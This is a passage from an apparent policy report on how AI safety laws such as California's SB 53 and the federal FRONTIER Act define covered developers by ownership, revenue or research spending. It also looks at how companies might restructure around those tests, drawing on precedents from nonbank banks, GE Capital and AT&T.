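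The Amazon decision depended on Anthropic's small size at the time. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic would now exceed it unless Britain accounts for a tiny fraction of its sales, which totaled $33.2 billion worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If a new transaction gave the CMA grounds to investigate, it would then have to examine Amazon's influence.

Anthropic is tied to Google and Amazon by contracts as well as shares. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, according to *Anthropic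 IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the three cloud companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". None of them seems able to direct Anthropic alone, partly because it can play them off against each other. Under a test that requires a single controller, Anthropic could therefore count as independent of these companies, even though it would struggle to operate without them.

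The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) documented similar ties in a January 2025 staff report, using information it had demanded from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue, and varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not decide whether any investor controlled a developer or had broken the law.

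Ownership matters more directly to a tax on windfall profits. Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on its private investments, chiefly its Anthropic stake, between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. These gains aren't sales, so a tax on AI revenue would miss them. Many are also paper gains. In the first quarter, Amazon marked up its holdings by $12.3 billion after other investors paid a higher price for Anthropic's shares, according to Fortune (2026). A tax on such gains would need a rule for years in which the price fell.

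### Affiliates under California's SB 53

None of these stakes probably makes the investor an affiliate under SB 53. The statute requires affiliates to be linked by control but doesn't define control, so a California court would probably start with the state's corporations code. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares give them no power to direct management, and Microsoft doesn't appoint OpenAI's board. A court could still find control in Microsoft's contracts, but the CMA's decision is evidence against that.

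The answer would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic. Affiliates' revenue matters only for the $500 million test, and Anthropic now earns that much about every three days. Anthropic would have the same duties if Amazon were its affiliate. Amazon wouldn't become a frontier developer either, because the law combines affiliates' revenue but not their training.

The affiliate rule matters for a laboratory with little revenue. Alphabet and Nvidia reportedly bought stakes in Safe Superintelligence in 2025. If either company controlled the laboratory, that company's revenue would make the laboratory a large frontier developer once it began training a frontier model. If both are only minority investors, the laboratory would remain a smaller developer and wouldn't need a safety framework. A platform could therefore finance risky research through a minority stake without subjecting the laboratory to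 the stricter duties, whether or not it intended to.

New York's register won't name Amazon or Google as owners of Anthropic, which listed its shares six weeks before the duty to register begins.

### Licensing the model and hiring the staff

Large technology companies have also paid to license young AI companies' technology while hiring the founders and much of the staff. The AI company remains separate, at least legally. The best-known deals are below. Most of the prices come from press reports because the companies generally did not publish them.

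| Deal | What the buyer got | What stayed behind | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | A licence to the models; two co-founders and most of the staff | The company, the models and the Pi chatbot | $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | A licence to software agents and some data; the chief executive and about two-thirds of the staff | The company and the remaining staff | About $330 million |
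| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | A licence to the models; both founders and some researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | A licence to coding technology; the chief executive and some researchers | The product, the brand and about 250 staff | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | A licence to chip technology; the founder and other leaders | The company and its cloud service | About $20 billion |

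Of the companies left behind, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses, while Character.AI kept running its chatbots for consumers. Another AI company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf within days. Groq makes chips that run other companies' models, so a definition based on owning models would have little bearing on its deal with Nvidia.

In September 2024 the CMA found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, since the team, know-how and licence Microsoft acquired were together enough to count as a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but couldn't review it because Inflection did too little business there.

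These decisions show that a regulator can look past the form of a deal if the law lets it. In the United States, a deal's form matters more in deciding whether companies must report it in advance. They must report many large purchases of shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets, but a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't. The licences in these five deals were described as non-exclusive. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency would begin looking at deals in which companies hire a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up.

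The companies also had commercial reasons for arranging the deals this way. The buyers wanted particular researchers more than products, and hiring people is quicker than taking over a company with its debts and contracts. A non-exclusive licence let the start-up keep selling its technology, and the fees repaid investors. Windsurf had first agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI could have given it access to Windsurf's technology. A company can therefore gain most of a developer's abilities without owning it, though the deals don't prove that anyone was trying to escape a law.

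SB 53 would probably not have applied to the models in these deals. Inflection reported that its last model before the Microsoft deal used about 40 per cent as much computing as GPT-4, which would put it well below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a model above that threshold and then made a similar deal, it would keep its legal duties but lose most of the people who understood the model. The buyer would have those people and a licence, but no duties as a developer until it began its own large training run.

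### Ways around an ownership test

A company could put each training run in a separate subsidiary. A majority ownership test would still cover the parent. Under SB 53, the subsidiary would still have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and its parent's revenue would make it a large developer. But the law's duties would fall on the subsidiary, which might have few staff and no assets except the weights, while the parent used the model.

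The company could also share ownership of the subsidiary with other platforms. If three platforms each owned a third and none controlled it, a majority test would not link it to any of them. SB 53 would still cover the subsidiary as a frontier developer, but probably not as a large one until its own sales passed $500 million. If one platform's engineers ran the training, California could argue that the platform had trained the model itself.

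A company could avoid an ownership test by paying a contractor to train a model, letting the contractor keep the weights and taking a long licence. SB 53 deals with this better, because the customer arguably "initiated" the training when it ordered the work. Initiation would be harder to prove if the customer had only described the abilities it wanted and left the contractor to decide how to train the model, or whether to adapt an existing one. The EU's definition of a provider is clearer because it expressly includes commissioned models.

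A platform could also buy a minority stake in a developer and exclusive rights to its models, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. A majority test would not cover the platform, but a material influence test might. SB 53's training test would cover the developer but not the platform. That is reasonable for a safety law as long as the developer decides how to train and release the model, but less so if the platform can change its own copy.

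A company could avoid an ownership test even more easily by licensing a developer's models instead of buying the developer. The training test wouldn't cover the licensee either, unless it did enough further training to pass the threshold itself. If the company had bought the developer and kept it as a subsidiary, the subsidiary would still be a frontier developer, and the buyer's revenue would count towards the subsidiary's total.

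A company could buy a frontier model outright without meeting SB 53's training test. Suppose a developer went bankrupt and sold only its weights to a company that had never trained a large model. The buyer would own the model and could release it, but wouldn't have trained it or initiated its training. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, treated the buyer in such a sale as the large developer if the seller transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model and kept none. A seller could have avoided that rule by keeping a licence to use the model.

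Legislators could cover these cases by keeping the training test and adding anyone who holds a frontier model's weights and has the right to alter and release the model. This would cover the buyer of a bankrupt developer's model, and Microsoft if its licence to OpenAI's models was broad enough. It wouldn't cover a cloud company that only hosted a model on the developer's instructions. The rule would need an exception for weights that anyone can download, or it would apply to every user of a large open model. It should also let companies that share a model divide the compliance work, since a second safety report on the same weights might add little.

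## Defining a company by what it spends on AI development

Somebody has to pay to develop a frontier model, whoever ends up owning or licensing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in July 2025 that safety laws should apply to the companies that spend the most on this work. A year later, a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, included a spending test, but for a narrower purpose than they had proposed.

Spending is in some ways harder to hide than revenue. If Microsoft bundles an AI assistant with its office software, it can avoid showing separate revenue for the assistant, but it has still paid the engineers who built it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI reduced AI's share of the group's revenue without reducing what the group spends on Grok.

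### The argument for a spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin by claiming that the risks of frontier AI come from everything a developer does, not just from the properties of individual models. Suppose a developer has a very capable AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be especially dangerous alone, but they could be together, and a law that applied to each model separately would not cover that danger. It also might not cover a system that runs dozens of small models in parallel, if each took little computing power to train.

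They compare banks with drug makers. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so American law mostly regulates drugs one by one. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law regulates the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because people keep finding new ways to attack or misuse a model after its release and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

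This is a good argument for giving developers broad duties, but not for using spending to decide which developers have them. A law triggered by training compute could impose the same duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law could be a sensible intermediate step.

They argue against relying on compute because the properties of models change too fast. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, developers used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute in pre-training. By 2025 the later stages took an estimated 10 to 20 per cent. Automated research would make the relevant compute even harder to count. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model with little compute, a compute-based law has to specify whether the new model is covered too.

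A law based on spending wouldn't need to answer that question or define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities it had found in any of its models, and report major decisions as it made them.

The last argument for a spending threshold is that the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than their models do and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A high threshold also exempts small companies and lets regulators concentrate on a few large ones.

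The claim about slow change is the weakest of these. The list of leading developers has stayed fairly stable while their budgets have changed considerably. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year, and by late 2026 it had committed to spending $70 billion on computing and infrastructure within twelve months. A threshold that covers only the leaders today could, in a few years, also cover many companies well behind them, as the compute threshold probably will. It would still exempt most start-ups, since few can spend $1 billion.

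Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim to produce models that learn from large and varied data, can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and can reason at least roughly as well as a typical person. Because plans count, a new laboratory with $2 billion to spend would be covered before it had spent most of the money. The sample law has no revenue test or compute threshold.

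### Splitting companies and spreading capabilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be obvious if a developer split its research among several companies to stay below the threshold, and point to several existing remedies. Courts sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies owe, or pool the assets and debts of a bankrupt group. In labour law, they can treat companies that share management and operations as a single employer. Banking regulators look at which companies are under common control.

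Several of these remedies require a court to review the facts of a case afterward, and courts are generally reluctant to disregard the separation between a company and its owners. A statute that adds up the spending of related companies from the start would be more reliable. The sample law contains no such rule, though Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to regulating "closely related groups" of companies.

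They find it harder to answer the objection that a spending test will miss dangerous companies once dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. Suppose it takes $1 billion to develop a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. If that cost fell at the rate Epoch AI estimated for computing needs, it would be about $63 million after two years and eight months. Many companies could then afford it while spending far less than the threshold.

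Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary in that world, because the most advanced systems would bring risks of their own, but concede that it might not be enough. If only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier could build such a model, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

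### From revenue to spending in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft had no spending test. It used the same training test as the state laws, but a frontier developer also needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A large frontier developer needed more than $500 million.

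The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the $50 million floor was new. Even a laboratory with no sales has some duties under the state laws, but it would have had none of a frontier developer's duties under the draft.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It removes the revenue floor for frontier developers and divides the larger ones into two tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test. The table compares the thresholds.

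| Law or proposal | Training test | Size tests | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | More than $1 billion of AI research spending | Previous calendar year, or plans for the current one |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
| June draft | More than 10^26 operations | Any duties: more than $50 million in revenue. Large: more than $500 million | Previous calendar year |
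| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold covers three years of spending, so a company could reach it by spending about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The top tier works out to about $3.3 billion a year.

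The larger difference is that the bill keeps the training test. A company that spent $20 billion on many small models, none trained with more than 10^26 operations, would have no duties under it. Spending determines only how strictly the bill regulates a company that has already trained a frontier model. The bill therefore keeps the weaknesses of a compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal was meant to avoid.

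The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the duties in each tier. Every frontier developer has reporting duties much like those in SB 53, but normally has 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. At least every six months, very large developers must have a licensed outside organisation judge whether the framework is good enough.

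The bill would make all frontier developers liable for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 does not penalize the smallest ones. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, gave the clearest reason for the spending test when he said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary paperwork (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This doesn't explain why the bill also requires revenue, since a laboratory that can spend $1 billion can presumably afford an auditor even if it has no customers.

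### What counts as development spending

The bill counts all amounts "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It doesn't limit them to frontier models, or even to foundation models. It uses the definition of artificial intelligence in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

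Recommendation systems therefore count, so Amazon would have to include the cost of improving the software that suggests products to shoppers, and Google the cost of the systems that choose advertisements. Research on self-driving cars also counts, because a car's software makes decisions that affect a real environment. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample covers only research aimed at models with broad abilities, so it would leave out most of this work.

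Counting spending on every kind of AI makes no difference to a specialist developer, whose spending is nearly all on general models. But once an integrated platform has trained one frontier model, all its spending on AI development counts towards the higher tiers.

Leased computing counts if the company uses it for development. The bill covers amounts "paid or incurred", however the company's accountants treat them, so Anthropic would have to include what it spends on training with rented machines. Running a finished model for customers isn't on the list of activities, so its cost probably doesn't count. Microsoft and Google would have to divide the cost of machines used for both development and running finished models. They could use records of how many hours each chip spent on each task, which is easier than deciding how much of a subscription is AI revenue.

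It is less clear how the cost of building a data centre counts. Under the bill, it doesn't matter whether a company has "capitalized" a cost, meaning spread it over several years in its accounts. If a company pays $6 billion for a building that it will use only for training, the whole $6 billion seems to count when it pays. Renting the same building for $600 million a year would add only $1.8 billion over the 36 months. The bill doesn't specify how to treat a building that has several uses or whose use changes after construction.

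The amounts are large enough to determine a platform's tier. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the September quarter of 2026. If only a quarter of that went to AI development, Microsoft would have passed the $10 billion threshold in three months.

The bill also doesn't specify whose AI the spending has to develop. Amazon built data centres in which Anthropic trains Claude. On a literal reading, Amazon's construction costs are attributable to AI development, and so are Anthropic's payments for using the machines. A regulator could sensibly count only the payments by the company doing the training, but the definition doesn't require this. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI probably doesn't count, because Microsoft paid for shares, although OpenAI could spend the money on training.

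Nvidia's chip design probably doesn't count either, because a chip can run AI but isn't a system that makes predictions or decisions. Someone could still argue that designing chips especially for AI is "attributable to" AI development. Nvidia spent almost $29 billion on research and development of all kinds in the three years to January 2025, so counting chip design could push it past $10 billion. For now this matters little, because Nvidia's published models are well below the training threshold.

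### Counting the cost

A spending test needs rules for which costs count, and every exclusion is a possible loophole. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a 2025 paper by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, proposes seven principles for writing such rules. The principles are meant to prevent companies from gaming the count, avoid discouraging safety work and produce consistent results across companies and jurisdictions.

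Whether a company meets a spending threshold can easily depend on which costs are counted. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The hypothetical developer below spends $1.11 billion over three years, just enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's lower spending test.

| Cost | Amount | How a company could exploit its exclusion |
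|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $230 million | Train on machines it owns, if only rent counted |
| Experiments and failed runs | $350 million | Describe most of its training as experimental |
| Producing artificial training data | $150 million | Pay for a large model to write the data, then train a smaller model cheaply |
| Researchers' and engineers' pay | $250 million | Use engineers' work instead of computing to make models better |
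| Bought data and licensed models | $60 million | Start from someone else's model |
| Safety testing and security | $70 million | Relabel ordinary training as safety work |

Leaving out any one of experiments, artificial data or pay would take this developer below $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's wording is broad enough to cover a platform's advertising software, but it also appears to include all three of these costs, so a developer would find it hard to escape the bill by moving money from one kind of research to another.

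AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, and the bill doesn't specify whether the value of those shares is an amount "paid or incurred". If it isn't, a developer could reduce its counted spending by paying staff more in shares and less in cash, or by giving a cloud company shares in return for computing. The bill is also unclear about how much to count when a company buys a start-up mainly for its researchers and models, since only part of the price may be attributable to AI development.

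Counting safety work toward a spending threshold can discourage developers just below it from doing more. A developer that had spent $990 million could be classed as large after spending another $10 million on testing its models for dangerous abilities. Excluding the cost of safety would remove this disincentive, but much of the training that stops a model from giving harmful answers also makes it more useful to customers, so a company could call a good deal of that training safety work. A narrower exclusion for outside testing and for guarding model weights would be easier to check.

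Companies already have some practice measuring research costs, because the United States gives them tax credits for research. The credit gives a company a reason to report as much research spending as it can, while the FRONTIER Act would give it a reason to report less. Officials could compare the figures a company reports for each, although they wouldn't match exactly, because the credit covers wages and rented computers, for example, but not buildings.

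The bill sets deadlines for rules on safety frameworks, auditors and modified models, but it doesn't direct anyone to write rules on how to count development spending. Unless officials issued guidance, each company would choose its own method and defend it if challenged.

### The affiliate rule and its intermediary

The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so a group couldn't normally count as small by splitting its research among subsidiaries. But the Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. It omits the word "directly", which SB 53 includes when it refers to control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

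Alphabet owns Google through a holding company, XXVI Holdings, and this indirect control makes Alphabet an affiliate of Google. XXVI Holdings controls Google directly, so on a literal reading it isn't an affiliate, although the companies on either side of it are. On the same reading, if a platform owned an AI laboratory directly, the platform's revenue and spending would not count towards the laboratory's total.

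A court would probably include direct parents anyway, because the rule is obviously meant to treat a group as one business, and it makes no sense to cover companies linked indirectly but not those linked directly. Still, the same wording was in the June draft and remained after the bill was rewritten. A company facing penalties of millions of dollars a day would have good reason to argue in court that the rule excludes direct parents. Congress could prevent that argument by inserting the words "directly or".

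### Four invented companies

The next table applies three sets of rules to invented companies. Each company has trained one model above 10^26 operations, so they differ only on the size tests. The table assumes that all of a group's revenue and spending counts, and that the platform with the small team spends nothing on other kinds of AI.

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
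|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory | None | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Mid-sized laboratory | $300 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
| Platform, small model team | $80 billion | $220 billion | $600 million | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| Platform, large model team | $300 billion | $800 billion | $60 billion | Large | Large | Very large |

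The mid-sized laboratory moves up a tier under the FRONTIER Act because the bill counts its research budget, whereas the other two count only sales. The laboratory would have to publish a safety framework, which SB 53 doesn't yet require of it.

The platform with the small team moves down because its revenue from shops or advertising no longer makes it a large developer. That is a clear improvement for a safety law, but it depends on the assumption about spending on other AI. If the platform also spent $3 billion on improving its recommendation software, its total would be $3.6 billion and it would count as large, even though its frontier model would be no more dangerous.

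The June draft excluded the new laboratory, and the July bill restored it, but only to the lowest tier. The laboratory has spent more than enough for the highest tier and misses it only because it has no customers. The affiliate wording could make this gap much wider. If the platform with the large team moved its research into a directly owned subsidiary that sold nothing, the bill, read literally, would treat that subsidiary just like the new laboratory.

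Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, noticed that the revenue test misses laboratories without revenue. He would classify a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test. This would move the new laboratory into the top tier, but it would also move up the platform with $220 billion in revenue and a small team, which the spending test had kept out. It would be better to drop the revenue test and rely on spending alone, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample does. The spending test in New York's October bill is narrower because it counts only spending on frontier models.

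The FRONTIER Act would at least respond quickly once a laboratory began making sales, because it recalculates the totals on the first day of every month. Suppose a laboratory that has already spent $1 billion earns nothing in 2026 and then $2 billion a year at a steady rate. Its sales would pass $50 million in January 2027, so it would become a large developer on 1 February. SB 53 would not treat it as large until January 2028. But its total sales would not pass the $5 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's top tier until the middle of 2029, however much it spent on research.

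### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years, and could raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending but not lower any of them. The review would have to consider inflation and "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Inflation is a reason to raise a spending threshold, but greater efficiency can be a reason to lower it, since it lets a company build an equally dangerous model for less money.

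Efficiency can also justify raising a threshold, if models that were once exceptional have become common and harmless. The official could raise the threshold in that case, but could never lower it. King would let the official move the compute threshold in either direction, and would also cover models that scored highly on official tests of dangerous capabilities. It would make sense to let the official lower the spending threshold too, although a regulator could then bring companies under the law without a vote in Congress.

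### Reception and prospects

The June draft met strong opposition, much of it over a clause that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter". The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

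The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers in a few areas, including reporting and audits related to catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws the clause targets, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether it applies to laws already in force. If the clause displaced them, the federal size tests would largely replace the $500 million revenue test that all three states now use.

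Some critics of the draft welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found it "meaningfully better". King quotes both and considers the act the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI, mainly because it would let licensed outside experts decide which safety practices are adequate instead of fixing them in the statute.

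As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill beyond its introduction on 23 July and its referral the same day to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported later that month, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Like Senator Sanders's bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

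## How companies have restructured around legal definitions, and what stopped them

Each of these definitions gives some company a reason to reorganise. American regulators have dealt with this problem in other industries. Retailers and brokerages once owned what were effectively banks by having them drop one of the two activities that legally defined a bank. General Electric escaped stricter rules by selling half of a giant lender, and AT&T argued that its telephone business exempted everything else it did.

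### Nonbank banks

The US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that controlled two or more banks under Federal Reserve supervision and restricted their other businesses. It defined a bank by its charter, so any national bank, state bank, savings bank or trust company counted.

Companies that owned only one bank were exempt, and at first they were mostly small local firms. Large banks then adopted the same structure to move into property, insurance and other fields (Omarova and Tahyar, *That Which We Call a Bank*, 2012). By the end of 1969, more than 890 one-bank companies held 43 per cent of deposits in the country's insured commercial banks. Congress ended the exemption in 1970.

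Meanwhile Congress had narrowed the definition of a bank. From 1966 an institution was a bank only if its depositors had a legal right to withdraw their money on demand, and from 1970 only if it also made commercial loans. Legislators wanted to leave out small institutions that posed little danger, but the change also let a company avoid the Act by giving up either demand deposits or commercial loans.

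Some institutions kept lending to businesses but offered accounts that worked like ordinary checking accounts, except that the institution kept a seldom-used right to demand notice before a withdrawal. Others offered ordinary checking accounts and bought companies' short-term debt on the open market instead of making commercial loans. Both kinds became known as "nonbank banks". The Los Angeles Times (1986) named Merrill Lynch, the retailer J.C. Penney and the conglomerate Gulf & Western among the firms entering the field. Dimension Financial had applied to open 31 such banks in 25 states, when federal law restricted banking across state lines.

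In 1984 the Federal Reserve rewrote its regulations to cover both kinds. Deposits would count if customers could withdraw them on demand "as a matter of practice", and buying companies' short-term debt would count as commercial lending. Dimension and others sued, and in January 1986 the Supreme Court ruled for them without dissent. Chief Justice Burger accepted that there was "much to be said" for regulating institutions that did the same work as banks. But he wrote that a legal right to withdraw money on demand was not the same as a usual practice, and that the Federal Reserve had "no power to correct flaws that it perceives" in a statute.

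The Federal Reserve's earlier decisions weakened its case. In a 1977 matter involving D. H. Baldwin, a piano maker that had moved into finance, the Fed had concluded that Congress should decide whether to treat such "near-banks" as banks.

The Act also let the Federal Reserve issue regulations to "prevent evasions", and in 1985 a federal appeals court relied on those words to block U.S. Trust's nonbank bank in Florida. Burger wrote in a footnote that the clause let the Federal Reserve enforce the Act within its existing limits but not change those limits. The appeals court then reversed itself, and Judge Brown wrote that the Supreme Court's decision "squarely rejects the reasoning" of the earlier opinion.

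Congress closed most of the gap in August 1987 with the *Competitive Equality Banking Act*, which counts any institution with federal deposit insurance as a bank, whether or not it makes commercial loans. An uninsured institution still counts if it makes commercial loans and takes deposits that customers can withdraw on demand or by cheque. The new test was harder to avoid because few people would put their savings in an uninsured bank, whereas a retailer could easily do without commercial loans.

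Companies that already owned nonbank banks on 5 March 1987 could keep them, but the banks could not start new activities or, after a year, grow by more than 7 per cent annually. An owner that took control of another bank lost the exemption and had 180 days to sell. Congress also exempted certain industrial loan companies, state-chartered lenders that can take some insured deposits. General Electric later owned one in Utah.

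### GE Capital

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress wanted to supervise large lenders and insurers that were not banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets a council of regulators put a "nonbank financial company" under the Federal Reserve if its collapse could threaten the country's financial stability. To qualify, an American company must be "predominantly engaged in financial activities", which means that it and its subsidiaries meet at least one of two tests:

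financial revenue ÷ total revenue ≥ 85%

financial assets ÷ total assets ≥ 85%

General Electric as a whole would have fallen below both the revenue and asset thresholds. In 2012 its finance arm, GE Capital, brought in less than a third of the group's revenue and held about four-fifths of its assets. But the test applies to a company and the subsidiaries below it, so regulators could apply it to GE Capital alone. A similar test based on AI's share of a company's business could cover Google's AI subsidiaries even if Alphabet as a whole fell below the threshold.

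The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated GE Capital in July 2013. The company had been the largest US issuer of commercial paper, a kind of short-term company debt (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016). Money market funds, where many people keep cash, held much of it. If GE Capital had failed, investors might have rushed to withdraw from those funds, and banks that borrowed in the same markets could have run short of money.

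In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. The changes were large:

| GE Capital | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Loans to American consumers | $50 billion | None |
| American deposits | $30 billion | None |

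General Electric disposed of about $272 billion of assets. The largest piece, with $87 billion, was its consumer lender, Synchrony, which became an independent public company. General Electric also guaranteed most of GE Capital's remaining debt, merged the old finance company into the parent, and transferred the business to a new subsidiary.

The new subsidiary inherited the designation in that merger. The council ended it in June 2016, after its annual review, because a failure at GE Capital had become much less likely to spread. GE Capital would still have been hard to wind up in bankruptcy, and the guarantee had shifted some of the risk to General Electric, which had credit lines with 44 financial institutions.

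Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, said the decision showed that designation was a "two-way process", according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. Better Markets' *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016) treated it as proof that the reform was working. That goes a little too far, because the designation was probably one of several reasons for the sales. General Electric gave business reasons, including good prices and the difficulty of running a lender that relied on short-term borrowing.

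### AT&T and the common-carrier exemption

A common carrier is a business that transports goods, passengers or messages for the public, such as a railway or telephone company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving customers, but a 1914 law exempts "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce" because other agencies regulate them.

AT&T sold iPhone customers "unlimited" mobile data but, from 2011, sharply slowed connections for customers who used more than a set amount. The FTC sued in 2014. AT&T argued that the whole company was exempt from the FTC's authority because its telephone service was a common-carrier service, even though mobile data was not one at the time.

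After three judges agreed with AT&T in 2016, the FTC warned in a petition quoted by The Daily Dot that companies might become common carriers "by offering new services or through corporate acquisitions". It mentioned Google and ExxonMobil, which operates common-carrier pipelines. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, argued in a brief that some businesses could escape both the FTC and the communications regulator. The judges had tried to limit the ruling, noting that AT&T's status didn't rest on buying "some minor division" unrelated to its main business, according to PYMNTS. But that left courts to decide how large a carrier business had to be before it exempted the rest of the company.

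A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in February 2018. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, Judge McKeown (2018) held that the exemption covered a carrier only while it was acting as one. Some carriers also ran amusement parks before 1914, and courts already understood the term that way. The same sentence of the statute exempts banks completely, so Congress had used both kinds of exemption together. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million.

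AT&T hadn't reorganised to avoid the FTC, but the ruling removed a reason to do so, since buying a small telephone company would no longer protect a large advertising business. An AI law that applies to activities rather than whole companies would have the same advantage. SpaceX's rocket business wouldn't affect xAI's duties, and Amazon would have duties for training Nova but not for selling groceries.

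Someone must still classify each activity, and the classification can change. The US Federal Communications Commission classified mobile data as a common-carrier service in 2015 and reversed that decision in 2018.

### Evading a law and complying with it

The owners of nonbank banks and General Electric both changed their businesses to leave a legal category. A nonbank bank that added a notice clause to its accounts still took deposits and lent money much as a bank did, but General Electric gave up most of the borrowing and lending that had made its finance arm dangerous.

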